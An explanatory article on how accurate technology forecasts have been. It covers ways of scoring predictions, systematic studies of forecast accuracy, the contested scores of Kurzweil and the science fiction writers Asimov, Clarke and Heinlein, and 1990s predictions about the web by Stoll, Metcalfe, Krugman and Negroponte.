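# How accurate popular five-year technology predictions have been

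## What counts as a five-year technology prediction, and how is one scored?

A five-year technology prediction is a public statement that something will be true of a technology by a date about three to seven years ahead. Executives make such predictions when they announce products, market research firms sell them as sales forecasts, and scientists and investors offer them in interviews. Sceptics also make them when they say that a technology will still not work in five years or that the public will have lost interest by then. A prediction's horizon is the time between the day it is made and the date it names.

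Five years is long enough for a prototype to become a mass-market product, and short enough to matter to someone deciding now what to build, buy or study. It is also short enough for anyone to go back and check the prediction, though few people do. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked at forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known of those forecasting studies had ever checked how the forecasts turned out.

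To be checkable, a prediction must specify a technology, an event or quantity, a place and a date. A 1977 forecast quoted by Muehlhauser does this by saying that the average car in the United States would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. A 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" is ambiguous. If it means thousands of people, the early internet provided it in one decade; if it means millions or billions, that happened in a later decade. The forecast therefore has no single resolution, meaning a decision, by stated criteria, on whether it came true.

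Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers who tried to verify it found two sources, neither with a figure for 2000, and had to estimate the number with some guesswork.

For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), a study Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, accepted a forecast for checking only if it had a clear time frame, was old enough to judge, came from an identifiable method and used specific enough language. Of 769 forecasts from 16 documents, 761 passed. The team could establish the outcome of only 435, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of evidence, and 41% of those needed at least moderate interpretation. For example, a 1964 document predicted that by 1984 the military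 would be using a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon. Because the bazooka dates from 1942, the checkers concluded that they were probably misreading the forecast. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) had already measured how much interpretation technology forecasts need.

These forecasts came from government agencies and research institutes. Predictions made on a conference stage are usually less precise, and speakers seldom explain their method.

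### Four kinds of claim

Much of the looseness comes from one source: the same sentence can be about quite different things. Take "cars will drive themselves by 2020".

| Kind of claim | What it is about | "Cars will drive themselves by 2020", on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | What a technology will be able to do | A car can complete ordinary trips on public roads with no human help |
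| Availability claim | Whether a product or service will be on offer to the public | People in at least one city can buy such a car, or hail a robotaxi (a taxi that carries passengers with no human driver in the car) |
| Adoption claim | How many people will use or buy it, or how much they will spend | One car journey in ten happens without a human driver |
| Consequence claim | What its use will do to jobs, firms or society | Taxi drivers are out of work, or families stop owning cars |

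The thresholds in the right-hand column are invented, because the original sentence contains none. Without a stated threshold, the person who made the prediction and a critic may both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether it came true, one pointing to a demonstration on a test route and the other to ordinary traffic.

The readings also tend to come true in the order of the table, if they come true at all, with years between them. Mullins found this with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, since engineers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. When a prediction's wording doesn't settle which kind of claim it is, a fair scorer tries each reasonable reading. Muehlhauser notes that a vague forecast still has a clear verdict if every reasonable reading is true, or every one is false. Otherwise the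 verdict depends on the reading.

These kinds of prediction may differ in how often they come true. In an earlier forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave an impression formed from tracking down many old predictions. Futurists had been fairly good at predicting what would be technically feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting which products would be popular or what the social consequences would be. Muehlhauser also thought that respectable opinion at any given time had badly underestimated what would be feasible, and wished for a systematic survey.

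### Measures of accuracy

To illustrate each measure, suppose an analyst gives a 70% probability that annual worldwide sales of a new gadget will reach 20 million units in year five. Sales that year are 8 million, and they first reach 20 million in year eight.

A prediction is a hit if it came true as worded by its date, a near miss if it came true a little late or fell a little short of its quantity, and a miss if it did worse than that. Mullins set the margin for timing at 30% of the horizon, which for a five-year prediction is a year and a half either side of the date. Mullins counted everything inside the margin as a success and everything outside it as a failure, including events that came too early. Early arrival doesn't count against a prediction that something will happen *by* a date, but it does disprove a prediction that it won't. For quantities, Mullins also recorded partial success,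 as with a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005, when the true figure was 36%. The gadget forecast is a miss because it reached only 40% of its quantity on time and came true three years late, twice the margin.

**Years late** is the actual date minus the predicted date. The gadget forecast scores +3, and an event that arrived three years early would score −3. If one forecast is three years late and another is three years early, their average signed error is zero, which shows no lean in either direction, but their average absolute error is three years. Mullins reported both figures for this reason. An event that has not happened yet has no actual date, so the worst predictions drop out of the average and the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Those predictions can only be given a minimum error, such as "at least six years late".

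The **forecast ratio** is the predicted quantity divided by the actual one. A forecast of 20 million when the actual figure was 8 million has a ratio of 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, a ratio above 1 means it was too high, and a ratio below 1 means it was too low.

A plain average of ratios can mislead. Suppose one forecast is four times too high (a ratio of 4) and another is four times too low (0.25). The plain average is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests that the forecaster tends to guess about twice the true value. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this. In base 10 they are +0.60 and −0.60, which average to zero, and zero converts back to a ratio of 1. The result is called the geometric mean of the ratios.

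The more common measure, percentage error, has a similar flaw. The analyst's 20 million is 150% above the true 8 million. A rival who guessed 3.2 million would have been too low by the same factor of 2.5, but with an error of only 60%. A guess of zero or more can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage. Tofallis (2021) showed in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that choosing between forecasting methods by average percentage error therefore systematically favours those that guess low, and that using the logarithm of the ratio avoids this bias.

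A ratio is also more informative when compared with that of a simple forecast. Suppose people bought 2 million gadgets in the year the analyst made the prediction. A no-change forecast, which assumes the present value will persist, would have given 2 million for year five. Its ratio would be 0.25, an error by a factor of four, so the analyst did better than assuming no change, despite missing by a wide margin. Where past figures exist, trend extrapolation (continuing the measured trend) is a tougher benchmark. Muehlhauser found that historical forecasts seldom allow either comparison.

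The **Brier score** applies to forecasts with a stated probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The gadget forecast, which gave 70% to something that did not happen, scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The version commonly used for yes-or-no events, described in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, averages these squares over a set of forecasts. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the original version, which adds up the squares for every possible outcome, including both "it happens" and "it does not". On that scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the gadget forecast scores 0.98.

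Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. The squaring achieves this. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q, the score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Anyone who tried to beat the system with unjustified certainty was therefore, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself". A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who believes 70% but says 100% can expect 0.30.

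In Brier's own example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained three times in the ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The ten forecasts therefore showed some skill. A single score, such as the analyst's 0.49, is weak evidence either way, because anyone whose 70% forecasts are sound will still be wrong three times in ten and score 0.49 each time.

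Popular predictions rarely include a probability, so this measure usually can't be applied to them. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues point out in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* that accuracy research is effectively limited to forecasts with a clearly resolvable event and a stated probability. They try to widen it by inferring probabilities from a forecaster's words, but Muehlhauser wanted to see more validation of that method before relying on it. Simply treating a bare "will" as 100% would give every miss the worst possible score, even though the forecaster may not have meant certainty.

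**Correctness times difficulty.** None of these measures asks whether the prediction was hard to make. A person can build a fine record from statements like "in five years people will still use telephones". The research group Arb met this problem when it scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Its assessors gave each prediction a mark for correctness:

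- 0: unambiguously wrong
- 1: ambiguous, or a near miss
- 2: unambiguously right

They gave it another for difficulty:

- 1: common knowledge at the time
- 2: what most experts expected
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: ahead of the trend, or unusually specific
- 5: prescient, with no existing trend to build on

Multiplying the marks gives a score from 0 to 10. A safe prediction can score at most 2, and a prescient one that comes true scores 10. The gadget forecast scores 0 because its correctness mark is 0. A lenient assessor who called it a near miss and rated it speculative but on trend would give it 3. If sales had reached 20 million on time, it would have scored 6.

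The scheme suits popular predictions because it needs no stated probability, but it has weaknesses. A wrong prediction earns no points but carries no further penalty, so the scheme rewards long shots. A prediction of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of coming true has an expected score of at least 3, more than any truism can reach. The assessor also judges difficulty years later, knowing the outcome. Even Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, disagreed in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) with lowering the difficulty mark of one of Clarke's predictions to 3.

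### The selection problem

A lopsided list of predictions gives a misleading hit rate even if each prediction is scored fairly. People keep quoting old predictions that were funny or famous, which has little to do with how typical they were. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 predictions come true, a hit rate of 40%. If later writers keep quoting one in ten of the failures but only one in forty of the successes, their list has 60 failures and 10 successes, a hit rate of 14%. If they instead quote one in forty of the failures and one in ten of the successes, the hit rate is 73%. Muehlhauser observed selection in both directions, with writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible citing a few prescient examples and writers who think it hopeless citing a few disasters.

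Choosing forecasters by their successes can favour those with poor judgement. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, can be a sign of poor judgement, and supported the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts. Suppose ten reckless forecasters predict that every one of ten new products will be a hit, while ninety careful ones predict a hit only when the evidence is strong. One product takes off, and all ten reckless forecasters and nine of the careful ones predicted it. More than half of the forecasters who were right about that product were wrong about the other nine. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, describes how poor predictors tend to pick out a few of their accurate predictions and use them to sell the next round.

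Karnofsky addressed this by choosing Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than their predictions. He found them by searching for the "Big Three" of science fiction and taking whoever came up. Arb took predictions only from their nonfiction. This method still leaves out developments that nobody predicted. One reply to Muehlhauser's forum post complained that failing to foresee the home computer or the web at all is a worse mark against futurists than a prediction that fell short.

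The predictions in the following sections are also hand-picked. Each is well known, concerns the web, self-driving cars, virtual reality, voice assistants, chatbots or other AI, sets a date roughly three to seven years ahead, and has an original source for its wording and the day it was made. The set includes predictions by sceptics as well as enthusiasts, and hits as well as misses, with outcomes as of December 2026. Because the set is hand-picked, its share of hits is not a base rate, meaning how often predictions of the same kind have come true in the past. Nor can the set show that one kind of claim fails more often than another across all predictions. It can show the size and direction of particular errors and what the forecaster overlooked. Estimating a base rate requires a method like Mullins's, which was to choose the documents first and then extract every checkable forecast from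 them.

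## How often do technology forecasts come true in systematic studies?

The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce, collected and scored technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. In the first round, analysts checked 310 forecasts, and according to Mullins that round led to the 2013 article by Fye and colleagues. The second round was finished in 2012. New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, reports that analysts searched 300 documents from government, industry, universities and other public sources and extracted 2,279 forecasts. They found 2,092 of these specific and complete enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055.

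### Horizons of up to ten years

The Tauri analysts judged success by the same 30% margin for timing that Mullins later used. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that Fye and colleagues, using this rule, found success rates of about 38–39% for forecasts one to five and six to ten years ahead, and 14% for those eleven or more years ahead. The one-to-five-year rate is the closest these studies come to a base rate for five-year technology predictions.

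The figure is rough, since chance alone could shift it by about nine points either way if about a third of the 310 forecasts had horizons of up to five years. It also differs from the share of events that had happened by the predicted date. A 2015 forecast that a product would go on sale in 2020 counts as wrong if the product went on sale in 2017, but as right if it went on sale in early 2021.

The margin is a share of the horizon, so it is under eleven months for a three-year forecast and three years for a ten-year one. Equal success rates at five and ten years therefore fit a typical timing error that grows in proportion to the horizon. They don't mean that forecasters were as precise about timing at ten years as at five.

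Fye and colleagues recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including the technology's field, its maturity and complexity, and the type of publication. Only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as continuing a measured trend in cost or performance, gave more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. However, asking experts produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. If experts in 2000 had predicted a device for 2005 and it appeared in 2009, the forecast would have failed even though they were right about the device. When an expert makes a five-year prediction today, the date is probably less reliable than the event.

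Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This only partly contradicts the common impression that technology forecasts are nearly always too optimistic, because the comparison leaves out predicted events that never happened. Counting those would presumably make the forecasts look more optimistic.

The second round had similar results for method and horizon. According to New Space Economy, six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, and short-term forecasts did better than medium-term and long-term ones. But the analysts could not build a model to predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes. They suspected that chance or an unrecorded attribute played a large part.

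Muehlhauser found the comparison with random guessing unconvincing. In a long study of expert political judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had forecasters choose from fixed lists of answers. For example, they chose whether a state's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, so a random guess would be right one time in three. A forecast that a certain device will exist in 2005 has no such list, so it is unclear what a random guess would be.

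Tetlock studied forecasts about politics and economics rather than technology, but his "long-term" questions mostly looked three to five years ahead. Experts did worse on them than on questions one or two years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from the common claim that the study proves expert forecasts fall to chance within five years.

### Horizons of decades

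The drop to 14% did not recur in 2018, when Mullins scored forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. With the same 30% margin, 34% of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of those for longer periods. The subject matter may partly explain this, since only 128 of the 435 forecasts were about technology. Of those, 37% succeeded, compared with 41% of forecasts about population, the highest rate, and 18% of those about the economy, the lowest. The margin is also very generous for long forecasts, because a thirty-year forecast can be nine years off in either direction and still succeed.

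Quantitative trends were again among the best methods, with a 48% success rate, compared with 16% for expert forecasts. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, so the 16% may reflect that report more than experts in general.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) evaluated 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, had listed in a 1967 book as very likely in the last third of the century. Eight reviewers judged that fewer than half had arrived by the century's end. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the difference to falling costs and rising performance in computing, which were already visible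 in 1967 and continued as cheaper components let more people experiment with the technology and contribute to it. Mullins could verify 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why. These findings give little reason to place more trust in five-year predictions about AI and self-driving cars than in other five-year predictions. Albright's panel judged whether innovations had appeared within 33 years, and a steady trend in the cost of computing helps far less with predicting the year a particular product will work well enough to sell.

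Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found much higher accuracy at horizons of 20 to 30 years. They took 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements. They described the overall accuracy as quite high. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

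Much of the gap between one study's 14% at long horizons and another's 76% comes from what each counts as true. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, a system in any technologically developed country had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. By this standard, "A tank munition will be laser-guided" is true once one such munition exists, however few tanks carry it. They read every forecast as a claim about capability or availability, gave partial credit, and did not penalise early arrival. They were strict in one respect, rewriting statements that something was possible if research went well as plain statements that the technology would be available.

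Adoption forecasts are rare in this literature. Kott and Perconti describe one exception, a series of annual checks that Halal published in 2013. The forecasts checked gave the year in which a technology would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. For forecasts made ten years ahead, the average error was +3/−1 years, though the checkers apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

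### One forecaster, five scores

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has published dated predictions since 1990, and estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 94%.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions | 94% (102) |
| Kurzweil, in a count that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated | 147 predictions | 86% (127) |
| Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil* | 172 predictions for 2009, graded by nine volunteers | 42% true or weakly true |
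| Armstrong, second group | The same book's predictions, graded by volunteers on the website Youtopia | 30% true or weakly true |
| Luu | The Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited | 7% |

Armstrong's volunteers rated the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. The predictions came from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and looked ten years ahead. Before recruiting the volunteers, Armstrong checked ten of the predictions at random and judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify.

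The five counts did not cover identical lists, but the larger differences come from how people graded.

Scorers differ in how they divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil was half right if these are two predictions, but if they are one, it was a miss or at best a partial hit. Counting statements separately can also lower Kurzweil's score. When three statements depend on a fourth that turned out false, Armstrong's method gives four misses, while Kurzweil may have counted one.

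The meaning of ordinary words matters as much. Commenters on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call a technology "common" once it was commercially available, whatever its price or prevalence, and to count a chip with several processing cores as several computers. If "common" only means available to buy, a prediction of widespread use is much easier to fulfil. Kurzweil may also have believed that some technologies were more widespread than they were, and the volunteers may not have heard of new ones.

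Lateness accounts for a smaller part. The 86% figure counts 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones, which were a year or two off. That allowance is not extreme, since the Tauri rule lets a ten-year forecast be three years off. Leaving out undecided cases also has a modest effect, raising the first volunteer group's figure from 42% to 48% and the second's from 30% to 34%.

Armstrong's figures deserve the most trust because several people with no reputation at stake graded the predictions for one date from one book, whereas Kurzweil graded his own work and Luu graded alone. The volunteers' range of 30% to 42% is also close to the Tauri rate of 38–39% for horizons of six to ten years, although the criteria differ. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

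Replies to Armstrong raised two points that limit what even the 42% figure can show. First, nobody knows how often a well-informed reader in 1999 would have been right about the same questions, so there is no baseline for comparison. Second, many of the predictions were not independent. A forecaster can turn one belief about the growth of computing power into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, which will tend to come true or fail together. The 172 predictions therefore provide less evidence than their number suggests.

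### Science-fiction writers and their graders

Arb scored predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein that had even longer horizons than Kurzweil's. It collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and had contractors score the hundreds of predictions in them. The scores multiplied correctness by difficulty. Karnofsky set aside the few predictions with horizons under 30 years, and many of the others looked ahead 50 years or more. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he reported that Asimov got about half right, with predictions that were far from obvious at the time. Clarke had a similar hit rate with less impressive hits, and Heinlein was closer to 35%.

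Even that figure overstates Heinlein's skill, because some of his correct predictions were easy. He predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, along with cancer and tooth decay, so one of his two predictions about the cold was bound to be right. Other correct predictions, such as that nobody would travel through time, were safe. Karnofsky judged the three records together "mediocre" but far from hopeless, and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, likewise found them neither great nor terrible.

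These verdicts also depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer, who works at the organisation Sage, ran a small test of this by asking two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, to extract the technology predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Over repeated runs, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions and o1 found between 12 and 17, while Arb's human readers had found 14. In a typical run, 10 of Arb's 14 matched predictions on the model's list, and 7 of those 10 received the same correctness score. The models generally marked more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring their scores closer. One article is a tiny sample, but it shows that scorers can differ both in how many predictions they find in a text and in how harshly they grade each one.

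### What the better predictors had in common

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough and specific enough. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku 3%, and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Kaku's score covers about half of *Visions* (1997), which looked ahead to 2020 and beyond, and excludes statements that something "may" happen, since nothing could disprove them. Several other futurists, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, made predictions too vague to score.

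In 1998, Dixon predicted that homes would have a huge number of telephone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. He also predicted that people would be using paper-thin displays by then because screens were getting thinner. Both trends were real, but they did not determine what people would want to buy.

Kurzweil relied on trends too, and Luu found that he tended to round them up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that the rate would exceed a year every year within ten years. Luu put the actual rate at the time at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil knew that a single technology usually follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off, but he assumed that a new technology would always arrive to continue the exponential growth.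 His example complicates the finding that quantitative methods do best. Fitting a measured trend helped the forecasters in the Tauri data, but Kurzweil chose which figures to use and assumed that growth would speed up.

Luu also looked at people with better records. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of the public bets he had reported, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. Luu notes that this approach can never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Microsoft's leaders wrote memos in the 1990s that were broadly right about the future but gave too few dates to score.

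The most useful comparison for five-year predictions is a set of nine that Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, made in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scored them at 4.5 out of 9 as written, and at 7 or 8 out of 9 if being right about the direction was enough.

According to Luu, the better predictors knew their subject in technical detail, regularly received information from inside the industry, and reviewed their mistakes. The futurists, by contrast, applied one or two big ideas to every field, with a shallow knowledge of each. Yegge thought readers of Luu's first review had been too generous with the scores.

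The evidence for this contrast is thin. Luu chose the successful predictors from memory, partly because they had been right, so the selection problem applies here too. Luu replies that Yegge's record was not just a lucky streak, because Yegge stayed accurate after being noticed. Good information wasn't enough either. Steve Ballmer had plenty of it as head of Microsoft and still gave the iPhone "no chance" of winning significant market share.

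Yegge's record matches the much larger Tauri data on one point. He was usually right about where software was heading, but the changes came a little more slowly than he predicted.

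## What did forecasters of the 1990s get right and wrong about the web?

Unlike Yegge, forecasters of the 1990s often got the direction of the internet's development wrong as well as the timing. Official statistics make many of their predictions fairly easy to score. The International Telecommunication Union estimates how many people are online, and the US Census Bureau measures online sales. In 1994 perhaps 20 to 30 million people were using the internet, and the web was only a few years old. Some writers expected the web to transform shopping and publishing by the end of the decade. Others thought it would disappoint people or break down.

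### Stoll's case against online shopping

On 27 February 1995 *Newsweek* published "The Internet? Bah!" by Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades. Stoll wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, and scoffed at promises that people would order airline tickets over the network and that shops would become obsolete. He answered "Uh, sure" to a prediction by Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab, that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the whole article.

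Stoll's article gives no dates, so it is not strictly a five-year prediction. It also does not predict that the internet would die after 1996, although The Hustle's introduction claims it does. But Stoll was disputing claims about what would happen "soon", which can fairly be read as three to seven years.

If Stoll meant that nobody would offer such services, he was proved wrong within ten months. According to The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017), Amazon began selling books online during 1995, and Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of that year. Negroponte's prediction about books therefore came true on time if he meant ordering printed books. He may have meant electronic books, since Stoll mentioned the prediction while complaining about reading on a screen, and few people bought those before Amazon's Kindle reader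 went on sale in 2007.

Stoll was more accurate about how much people would buy online. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2003 Highlights* put online sales at 1.7% of all US retail sales eight years after the article, so shops were far from obsolete. Books had moved online faster, with web and mail-order sellers making 52% of their book and magazine sales there. On the daily newspaper's survival, Tait (2016) pointed out that *Newsweek* itself stopped printing 17 years after the article, though it later resumed.

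Stoll's argument against online shopping had four steps:

1. Shoppers need a safe way to pay, and there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet.
2. They also need to find things. Stoll had spent 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found a schoolchild's biography, a broken game and a picture of a London monument.
3. Selling requires salespeople, and the network had none.
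4. The sales figures confirmed all this, because one local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

The first two steps described early 1995 accurately, but the conclusion also assumes that nobody would fix these problems within a few years, which Stoll never argued. Gruber (2010) wrote that the problems were real, but that Stoll saw them as insurmountable when they were opportunities. Anyone who made payment or search work could expect to earn a great deal. The search engine AltaVista arrived before the end of 1995, and Quartz's *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet's greatest failure* credits the payment service PayPal and Google with later improvements.

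The claim about salespeople failed for a different reason. Nobody brought them to the web, but shoppers didn't need them for many goods. This was already evident from mail order. According to Internet News' *Report Forecasts 784% Increase in Online Shopping Revenues*, consumer catalogues sold over $51 billion of goods in 1997 without a shop floor.

Comparing a mall's sales in an afternoon with online sales in a month showed their relative size, but the important fact was growth. If the mall's monthly sales equaled about sixty afternoons' worth, online sales had to grow sixtyfold to match them, which takes six years if sales double every year. The research firm Forrester based its reasoning on growth. In IT World Canada's *What's Ahead for Retail and the Internet?*, it described a spiral in which satisfied shoppers persuade their friends, and the larger number of shoppers attracts more retailers.

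After rereading Stoll's article in 2017, *Newsweek* conceded his point that the internet lacks human contact. But he underestimated the internet's threat to privacy. In his 1995 book *Silicon Snake Oil*, he wrote that Big Brother would not find it easy to trace people, because obscurity and high costs would protect their privacy. He also wrote that video on demand would "remain a dream". Both predictions assumed that computing would stay slow and expensive. In 2010 Stoll called the article a "howler" and explained that he had been arguing against claims that the internet would solve everyone's problems.

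### Two predictions that growth would stop

Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, a widely used method of connecting computers in a building, wrote a column for the trade magazine *InfoWorld*. On 4 December 1995 he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", as quoted in Elon University's archive of early internet predictions. His prediction looked only about a year ahead, less than the others here, but few forecasters have checked a prediction so publicly.

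Metcalfe listed eleven reasons, including security breaches, demand for video and a lack of capacity. In Elon University's extract on capacity, he argued that the network coped badly with overloads and that flat-rate pricing could never pay for the capacity needed for continued growth.

Metcalfe's column predicted that the internet would collapse but did not define a collapse. Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, objected that the internet is a collection of separate service providers, so some may fail but the whole can hardly collapse. Metcalfe settled on a measure called a gigalapse, a single outage in which users lose a billion hours. With 50 million people online, the entire network would have to be down for 20 hours to reach that total. In the largest outage he knew of in 1996, at America Online in August, users lost 118 million hours. The forecast ratio, which divides the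 predicted loss by the actual one, is therefore at least 8.5.

In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) described keeping his promise to eat the article if he was wrong, which he did in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference in California. He wrote "I was wrong", but added that "we were lucky" and that he stood by his argument for more cooperation among providers. An outage less than an eighth of his threshold doesn't look like a narrow escape. The money for new capacity also appeared. The ITU's *Numbering cyberspace* (2001) put the capacity of international internet connections in 2000 at almost five times that of 1999.

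The economist Paul Krugman made a milder, longer-term prediction. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998), he wrote that the internet's growth would "slow drastically". He thought Metcalfe's law, which relates the number of possible connections in a network to the square of the number of participants, was misleading because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He added that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

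He sensibly started from a base rate for technology forecasts in general. He had reread Kahn's 1967 list of 100 likely innovations, which Albright's panel later scored, and found that only about a third had arrived. But he noticed that the successes were mainly in information processing, the field he went on to doubt.

The claim about growth was wrong, though the percentages give it some support. In the ITU's *MDG* summary, written to track the UN's Millennium Development Goals, the number of users rises from just under 400 million in 2000 to close to a billion at the end of 2005. That is growth of about 20% a year, down from 35% in 2000, but percentage growth slows on any S-curve. The number of people coming online each year rose from about 80 million in 2000, by the ITU's first estimate, to an average of about 120 million over the next five years.

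Krugman's comparison with the fax machine is harder to judge because he named no measure for either technology's effect. Snopes, a fact-checking website, quotes the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner, who pointed out that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion in 2014. That is weak evidence about 2005, because the figure dates from nine years later and market value does not measure a company's contribution to the economy. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the economic half of the prediction but calls the half about the internet's growth "completely, unequivocally wrong".

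Krugman later told Snopes that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong". He had at first misremembered the passage as part of a playful magazine piece written as if from 2098, until Snopes showed him that it came from a 1998 article in the business magazine *Red Herring*. The same article predicted a sharp drop in productivity growth, and Econlib (2014) quotes Krugman's later admission that he was wrong to doubt the productivity boom.

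### A billion users by 2000

In *Networks and Networks*, part of his book *Being Digital*, Negroponte (1995) guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000. The futurist John Naisbitt said in December 1995 that there "could be" a billion by then, according to Elon University.

Even on the generous reading that "by 2000" meant the end of that year, the forecast of a billion users was 3.2 times the ITU's first estimate of 315 million and about 2.5 times its later figure of just under 400 million. The total came close to a billion at the end of 2005, five years late. The rule Mullins used allows an error of less than two years for a forecast made about six years ahead, so this was a clear miss.

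Negroponte estimated that there were 20 to 30 million users in 1994. Reaching his forecast of a billion six years later required growth of 85% a year from the midpoint of 25 million. Actual growth was about 59% a year, so his forecast was about 2.5 times the actual total. A no-change forecast of 25 million would have done much worse, at only a sixteenth of that total. Negroponte's forecast was also more cautious than his own data implied. The number of hosts, meaning computers attached to the internet, was growing by more than 20% a quarter, which more than doubles it every year. At that pace, the number of users would have reached about two billion by the end of 2000.

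Negroponte based the guess partly on the countries where the number of hosts was rising fastest, among them Argentina, Iran, Peru and Egypt, which had each more than doubled their hosts in three months. But a country that goes from 50 hosts to 100 also doubles, so a high growth rate is weak evidence of how many people will be online. He had warned in the same passage that the number of hosts was a poor guide to the number of users.

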